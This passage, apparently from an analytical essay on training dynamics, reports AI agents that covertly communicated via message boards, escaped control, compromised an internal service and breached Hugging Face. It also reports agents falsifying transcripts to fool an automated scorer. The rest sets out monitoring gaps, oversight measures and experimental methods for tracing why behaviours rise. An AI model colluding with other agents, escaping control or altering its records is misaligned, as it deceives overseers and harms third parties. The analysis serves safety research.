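This hypothesis could explain why agents both made and answered requests. Suppose one agent asks for a missing file, a second uploads it, and the first completes its task. The first agent earns a higher reward, but the second gains nothing from the upload and may have lost time on its own task, so its own reward doesn't explain why it helped. Agents could have learned to help while training with the collaboration tool if they shared a reward for the joint result, but OpenAI doesn't say how it assigned those rewards. The model could also have learned to help from human text, before any reinforcement learning.

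Another possibility is that the communication was a by-product of cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that agents were unlikely to find the message board used in the July attack unless they were already exploring ways to cheat.

Evidence from July fits this account. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. If the share of impossible tasks changed during a training run, the rate of communication could change too.

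The agents' surroundings may have changed too. If notes stayed in place from one training step to the next, later agents had more of them to find. Suppose an agent checks a shared location in 2% of episodes and replies whenever it finds a note. If a note is there 5% of the time early in training and 50% late in training, the agent's rate of replying rises from 0.1% to 1%, even though its policy hasn't changed.

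OpenAI does not report running saved checkpoints under identical conditions, including the same notes, which would separate this effect from learning. Testing the generalisation hypothesis would also require a comparison run without multi-agent training, which OpenAI does not report either.

### Signals that nobody connected

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this behaviour several times before they recognised the larger problem.

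| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves the first known note for other agents | OpenAI reports none at the time |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and instances of disallowed internet access | Leaders of the July 5 response remain unaware of the message board |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an evaluation whose agents are using an improvised message board | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
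| July 5 | An alert follows an outage, and responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilds the service, and cyber evaluations resume on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security alert flags unusual account activity | OpenAI starts stopping the evaluation and connects it to Hugging Face the next day |

The break-in at Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13, two weeks after the June alert. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

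The published accounts only partly explain why nobody connected the signals. Different people handled them, and the responders in June and July treated them as security problems. On July 5, the responders were dealing with a compromised service, and the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident, and that handling it may require expertise from several teams.

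Gaps in monitoring also contributed. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations involved in the incident. It doesn't say whether a monitor covered the run it later charted. If one did, either the monitor didn't detect the rise or nobody responded to it.

OpenAI also doesn't identify the team that saw the message board in May or say whom that team told. Its review of how staff handled the early signals is still under way. Its two August documents differ on how serious the lapse was. The summary says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says they "could have".

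### How much the charts can show

After the incident, OpenAI used what it had learned about the behaviour to improve its monitors' recall. This is a sensible way to search old transcripts, but the resulting charts reflect that hindsight and don't show what a live monitor would have caught in May.

The rise could also look steeper than it was because the improvements to the monitors drew on the July incident. The monitors may detect the kind of communication seen then more reliably than earlier forms, so part of the apparent increase could come from a change in recall. OpenAI does not report recall for different points in the run.

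OpenAI also chose what to show. Several training runs contributed to the model, but the charts of probing and communication each cover only one run, and the probing chart covers only part of its run. OpenAI had little reason to invent findings that reflect badly on its own training, but outsiders can't tell whether the other runs followed the same pattern.

Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents in the July evaluations. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. A trend measured under one prompt might therefore look very different under another.

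### The outside investigation

OpenAI also invited investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found over six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Redwood Research.

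Some of the behaviour they describe is relevant to the generalisation hypothesis. Agents often joined in partly because they were inclined to help their "peers", and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. Rewarding each agent for its own score would not obviously encourage this. But the investigators saw the model only in July, so they can't tell whether multi-agent training produced the inclination.

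They also did not check OpenAI's training charts. Nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13, and the earlier incidents in training were outside their scope. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm its claims. Their analysis covered only agents that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, so it doesn't show how a typical agent behaved.

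Wijk and colleagues could not read all the material themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". Their data was also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. Their counts are therefore best read as estimates.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that, except where they note it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside reviewers influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

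### When agents falsify the record

The investigators found that some transcripts were unreliable. Agents wrongly believed that ExploitGym's automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In roughly 7% of transcripts, or about 90, an agent succeeded in altering parts of the record, so the command shown there was not the one that had run.

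Wijk and colleagues saw only small-scale falsification. In the cases they examined, it was aimed at fooling the automated scorer, not people, and the agents did not seem to be trying to alter their written reasoning.

OpenAI's account is more reassuring. The company observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use but says that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different logs, but they are hard to reconcile from the published descriptions.

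Falsified transcripts could also distort a chart of behaviour over training. If agents became better at hiding their actions, a monitor that relied on the recorded commands would catch a smaller share of them late in the run. Comparing transcripts with network logs that agents can't alter would help detect the falsification. Reading the agents' reasoning helped in this case because they stated their intentions openly.

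### Changes to the oversight of training

In an August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it would expand chain-of-thought monitoring. By August 26, it required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

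OpenAI also promised thresholds for intervening during reinforcement learning. Depending on a problem's severity, it would contain the problem immediately, address it during the run, or address it before the next run. To apply a threshold to a rate, OpenAI would need to measure that rate throughout training. It did this only in retrospect for the run behind the July incident.

In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The new monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

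OpenAI also replayed the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September case is the better test, because OpenAI had already studied the July incident when it improved its monitors. But one success isn't enough to tell how often the system would miss a breach.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the September incident. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risks, as in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make such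 arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Training resumed on October 1 without internet access, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language news article from The Insider. The article also describes a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case.

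Later in October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline training environments and tests in which OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of them. In some tests, the models try to communicate between tasks that are meant to be isolated.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the expanded monitoring. During frontier reinforcement learning, a language model reviews an agent's recent reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up space. If the reviewing model flags something, an investigating agent can read the available transcripts and run code to check the evidence.

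For some other activity, classifiers that use less compute than the reviewing model screen for problems first. OpenAI sends a random 5% of what they don't flag for further review, which can reveal problems they missed. Frontier reinforcement learning skips this screening, so measuring what the reviewing model misses there would require a separate sample.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But many of the new measures respond to individual incidents, and staff could handle every alert correctly without noticing that alerts were becoming more common. Plotting confirmed cases per 100,000 trajectories at each checkpoint would make a rise easier to see.

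Even that plot could mislead if training changes what the monitors can detect. OpenAI plans to use alignment reward models, which score behaviour during reinforcement learning, to discourage unsafe actions. If the reward models penalise the same signs a monitor looks for, the model being trained may learn to hide those signs instead of stopping the behaviour. A monitor that is not used to calculate the reward would give a better check.

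Written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures, which are how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control its content. Better base models and some architectural changes improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over it. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The same review of a later model might therefore find fewer cases even if its agents communicated just as often.

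## From a trend to its cause

OpenAI could chart the rise in severe communication between its agents, but it reported no comparison run that would show why it happened. The cause of most trends in training records is similarly unclear, because a behaviour can become more common without earning any reward.

### How an unrewarded behaviour can rise

A trend may accompany a behaviour that training does reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its chat models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. The reward applied only when the prompt asked for that personality, but creature words rose during training by nearly the same proportion in responses without that prompt.

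Longer outputs can also raise the share of games in which a behavior appears. Suppose an agent repeats itself in 2% of its messages. If it sends 10 messages per game, about 18% of games contain a repetition. If it sends 30, about 45% do, even though the rate per message is still 2%.

The agent may also reach different situations. Suppose it makes threats in 40% of positions where it is ahead and 10% of other positions. If training makes it better at capturing territory, so that it is ahead in 70% of positions instead of 20%, its overall rate of threats rises from 16% to 31%, even though its rate in each kind of position hasn't changed.

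Some rises are due to chance and would not recur if the developers trained the model again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model three times with the same recipe, changing only the random seed. All three versions reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

### What an explanation of a shift has to include

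Ciaperoni and colleagues describe training as a sequence of checkpoints in which

M_t = I_t(M_{t−1}),

where I_t is the intervention that turned one version into the next, such as a round of fine-tuning. An ordinary explanation method takes one model and describes why it behaves as it does. They argue that explaining a shift requires a method that takes the model before the shift, the model after it and the intervention between them:

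e = Φ(M_before, M_after, I).

They illustrate the difference with a small model they fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. For one prompt, a standard method applied to the fine-tuned model picked out "headache" as the most influential word. That result doesn't show whether the original model relied on "headache" just as much. When they compared the two models, they found that "mild" had gained the most influence.

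Subtracting one checkpoint's explanation from another's gives only a correlation. The difference may have nothing to do with the behaviour, or any further training might have produced it. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore list ten requirements, including that researchers measure both checkpoints in the same way, check that the result survives rewording and retraining, test the proposed mechanism by intervening on it, and find out when it first appeared.

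The placebo control in the example was a model trained in the same way on correct medical advice. Harmful training lowered the model's rate of recommending urgent care by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% interval), while the placebo model's rate did not change significantly.

Reinforcement learning needs control runs, such as training with random rewards, to help identify what caused a change. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that training one mathematics model with random rewards raised its accuracy on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason, but the model may have already seen the test problems. Without the random-reward run, a developer would probably have credited the whole 29.1-point gain to rewarding correct answers.

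The intervention I_t is harder to specify in multi-agent training because each update depends on a batch of games, and the opponents help determine what happens in those games.

One objection is that developers who can detect a harmful shift through evaluation and reverse it may not need to know what changed inside the model. Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that evaluation only describes symptoms, so it can't anticipate the next shift or guide a targeted fix, and a model that passes an audit may fail after a minor update. This is a good argument against only counting behaviours, but controlled experiments can also find causes without examining a model's internals. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words, and found that the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. It then removed the reward and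 filtered creature words out of other training data. Because it made both changes, a later decline in creature words would not show how much each contributed.

### Tests on saved checkpoints

The easiest test is to replay fixed situations. An evaluator saves a few hundred positions with the messages that led to them, gives each one to every checkpoint, and records what the agent does next. In the example about threats, every checkpoint would make threats at the same rate on the same positions, which would rule out a change in policy there. Replay holds the situation constant, unlike cross-play, where each game can unfold differently.

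Replay doesn't show why a policy changed. Its result may also depend on which checkpoint wrote the saved messages, since an early checkpoint given a history full of duplicates may continue the pattern. Replaying histories from both early and late in training would show whether the result depends on this.

Prompting an agent for or against a behaviour takes somewhat more compute, because the agent has to play whole games. If it scores worse when told not to repeat messages, repetition may help it win. But the instruction might also make the agent write less, which could itself lower the score. Even if repetition does help, that doesn't show that training produced it for this reason.

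A control prompt of similar length is useful because an intervention can change behaviour just by disturbing the model. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied a single agent that reasons about whether to join a conversation. Cutting off its reasoning halfway changed 28% of its decisions. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler changed 40%, so many of the changes probably came from disrupting the format rather than losing particular reasons.

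Steering tests whether something inside the model affects the behaviour, but it requires access to the weights, and the tool-use experiment showed that several features may produce a similar effect. Activation patching, a related technique, copies internal activations from one checkpoint into another while the model runs. When Ciaperoni and colleagues copied one late layer's activations from the original medical model into the harmful one, urgent-care recommendations rose by 11.8 points (95% interval 2.2 to 20.4). The reverse patch lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points. Patching an early layer had no significant effect.

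These results show that the late layer helps produce the shift, but not which part of training changed that layer. Patching a whole layer also transfers every difference in it, including those unrelated to the shift.

### Training again with a different reward

To test a reward term, developers can restart from a checkpoint, remove the term and continue training. Suppose game *i* earns S_i from everything except the message bonus and contains *n_i* messages that earn the bonus. In the Diplomacy run, its advantage was

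A_i = (S_i − S̄) + 0.02 (n_i − n̄),

where S̄ and n̄ are the averages for its group. A game with 30 more messages than average therefore gains 0.6. Removing the bonus deletes the second part and leaves the first unchanged. In versions of GRPO that divide by the group's standard deviation, removing a term also rescales the rest of the reward, so the two branches differ in more than the bonus.

This design measures the term's effect only from the branch point onwards. The agent could keep sending duplicates without the bonus if it had already formed the habit, or if sending more messages also helps it gain territory. If the opponents are also learning, they may adapt differently in each branch. Freezing them isolates the agent's own response but makes the experiment less like the original run.

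Removing a reward term can also create new problems. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training collapsed when an accuracy score was a tool-using model's only reward, and the model made excessive tool calls. The researchers had removed all the auxiliary rewards together, so the result doesn't show which one had prevented the collapse.

Researchers can also change a reward instead of removing it. *LocusRL* (2026), a study of language models in competitive games, reversed the sign of a rule-based reward while keeping the starting model and the reward for the final result the same. Performance was much worse in all three seeds, so the agents were responding to the rule-based reward. However, adding that reward with its original sign did not improve performance over using the final-result reward alone. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a single-agent study, rewarding correct answers to logic puzzles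 made a model use less code in its reasoning. Random rewards and rewards for correct formatting had no clear effect on code use, which suggests that the decline was not a general result of training.

The design that takes the most compute repeats the whole run with several seeds, with and without the term. It covers the training before any branch and shows how much the effect varies between seeds. In their experiments with reweighted losses and merged updates, Zeng and colleagues changed one part of training at a time but ran each version only once.

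Mendi and Bent show what can go wrong with single runs. They trained six models from the same checkpoint, three with a reward for correct decisions and three with an added reward for decisions that depended on the written reasoning. They measured how much more often a model kept its decision when given half of its own reasoning than when given filler.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
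|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Correct decisions plus dependence on reasoning | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

The averages differ by only 0.056, with a standard error of about 0.054. The second column of runs alone would suggest that the added reward had a large benefit, and the third alone that it did harm. Yet every figure was statistically significant when tested on that run's own decisions.

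Three seeds may be enough to detect a large effect. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a single-agent coding study, compared two ways of filtering the tests used in training. The rates of failure from exceeding resource limits were 17.3% and 49.0%, with standard deviations over three seeds of only 1.3 and 3.3 points. But three seeds give a poor estimate of the spread. For example, the standard deviation of 4.4 points in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* had a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. More seeds also don't test whether a result holds for another model, game or set of opponents.

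### Tracing a behaviour to particular episodes

A developer may also want to know which games caused a behaviour. The most direct test is to remove some games and train again, but repeating this for every game would take far too much compute. Gradient-based attribution instead estimates each episode's influence by measuring how closely its update matches one that would make the behaviour more likely.

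Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, apply this to one batch at a time, mostly in small control and navigation tasks. For each record *i*, they add up

⟨∇f(θ_j), ∇L_i(θ_j)⟩

over the updates *j* that use it, where *f* is the log-probability of the action of interest and L_i is the training objective for that record. In a driving simulation, they traced how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, whatever the traffic. Later, they came from similar traffic situations. As learning finished, no clear pattern remained.

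Looking at one batch leaves out how an episode affects the data the agent collects afterwards. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows that this omission can reverse the sign of an estimate. Suppose an early game discourages duplicate messages. If the developers delete it and hold all later games fixed, the final agent sends more duplicates. But if the agent plays new games after the deletion, it may send so many duplicates that other players stop cooperating, and training may then eliminate the habit. Rege also proves that even complete information about what would happen with the later data held fixed is not, in general, enough to work out the effect of collecting new data.

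*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. A single-agent model with 1.5 billion parameters was first given ten examples pairing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, some responses received a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the boosted responses lowered the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three seeds. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

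The attribution methods found the steps in which the model was learning something, but within those steps they did no better than chance. About 40% of the responses they ranked highest were boosted ones, compared with 9% by chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size, with no reference to the behaviour, did about as well. Gradient size worked because the bonus created differences in reward within groups, and GRPO makes no update from a group without such differences.

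Nautiyal also scored individual responses, using newly generated ones because the logs had not kept the original text. After adjusting for the responses' fluency, the AUROC was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three seeds. On a fresh sample from the second model, it fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Gradients for the tokens of "QZXBT" alone gave a more consistent signal, so attribution may work better on short passages than on whole episodes. That would help more with a repeated phrase than with a betrayal that develops over several phases.

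*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses approximate attribution to filter out harmful episodes while training language models. Such a filter could improve training even if its scores were too unreliable to show where a particular habit came from.

### Does the message bonus cause duplicate messages?

A branching experiment could test whether the message bonus caused the duplicates that Yan and colleagues found. All the results below are invented.

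Suppose duplicates began to rise after step 10. The researchers train ten copies of the step 8 checkpoint to step 25, five with the bonus and five without it. Each copy has its own seed, and all ten play against the same frozen opponents. The researchers need new runs with the bonus because they chose the original run after seeing duplicates increase, so its rate may be unusually high.

Each final model then plays 200 test games and sends about 8,000 messages. The researchers decide in advance to measure the share of messages that exactly repeat an earlier one to the same player in the same phase. A count per game would be misleading because agents without the bonus may send fewer messages of every kind.

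| Condition | Duplicates in each run (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With bonus | 18, 6, 25, 11, 15 | 15 |
| Without bonus | 5, 12, 3, 8, 7 | 7 |

If the researchers treat every message as an independent observation, they have 40,000 per condition. The difference is then 8 points with a margin of only 0.4, which looks conclusive.

However, the 8,000 messages from one run all come from the same trained model. If that model happened to pick up a repetitive style at step 12, the style affects all its messages. The researchers changed the reward for ten runs, so they have ten independent results. The standard deviations between runs are 7.2 and 3.4 points, and the standard error of the difference is

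√(7.2²/5 + 3.4²/5) ≈ 3.6 points.

With so few runs, the 95% interval is about 8 ± 8.8 points, which includes zero.

Shuffling the labels leads to the same conclusion. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. If the bonus had no effect, each division would be equally likely, and 16 of them (6.3%) give a difference of at least 8 points in either direction.

Longer tests would hardly help. The variance of a condition's average is

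(σ_run² + σ_message²/m) / n,

where *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the number of messages per run, σ_run is the spread between runs, and σ_message is the spread between messages within a run. With 8,000 messages, the second part is already tiny. Ten runs per condition with the same averages and spreads would narrow the interval to about 8 ± 5.4 points and exclude zero.

Such a result would show that the bonus increases duplicates from this checkpoint onwards. The 7% that remain without it would need another explanation. The researchers should also count duplicate diary entries, since a fall in these without the bonus would suggest that the habit rewarded in messages had spread to the diary. In five more runs, they could give the bonus only for messages that are not duplicates, to test whether the agent repeats itself because repetition is an easy way to get it.

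All the branches share their first eight steps, so only new full runs could show whether the effect depends on that starting point. Yan and colleagues spent about $30,000 on 50 training steps, or $600 per step. At that price, ten branches of 17 steps would cost about $102,000, and ten full runs of 25 steps would cost about $150,000.
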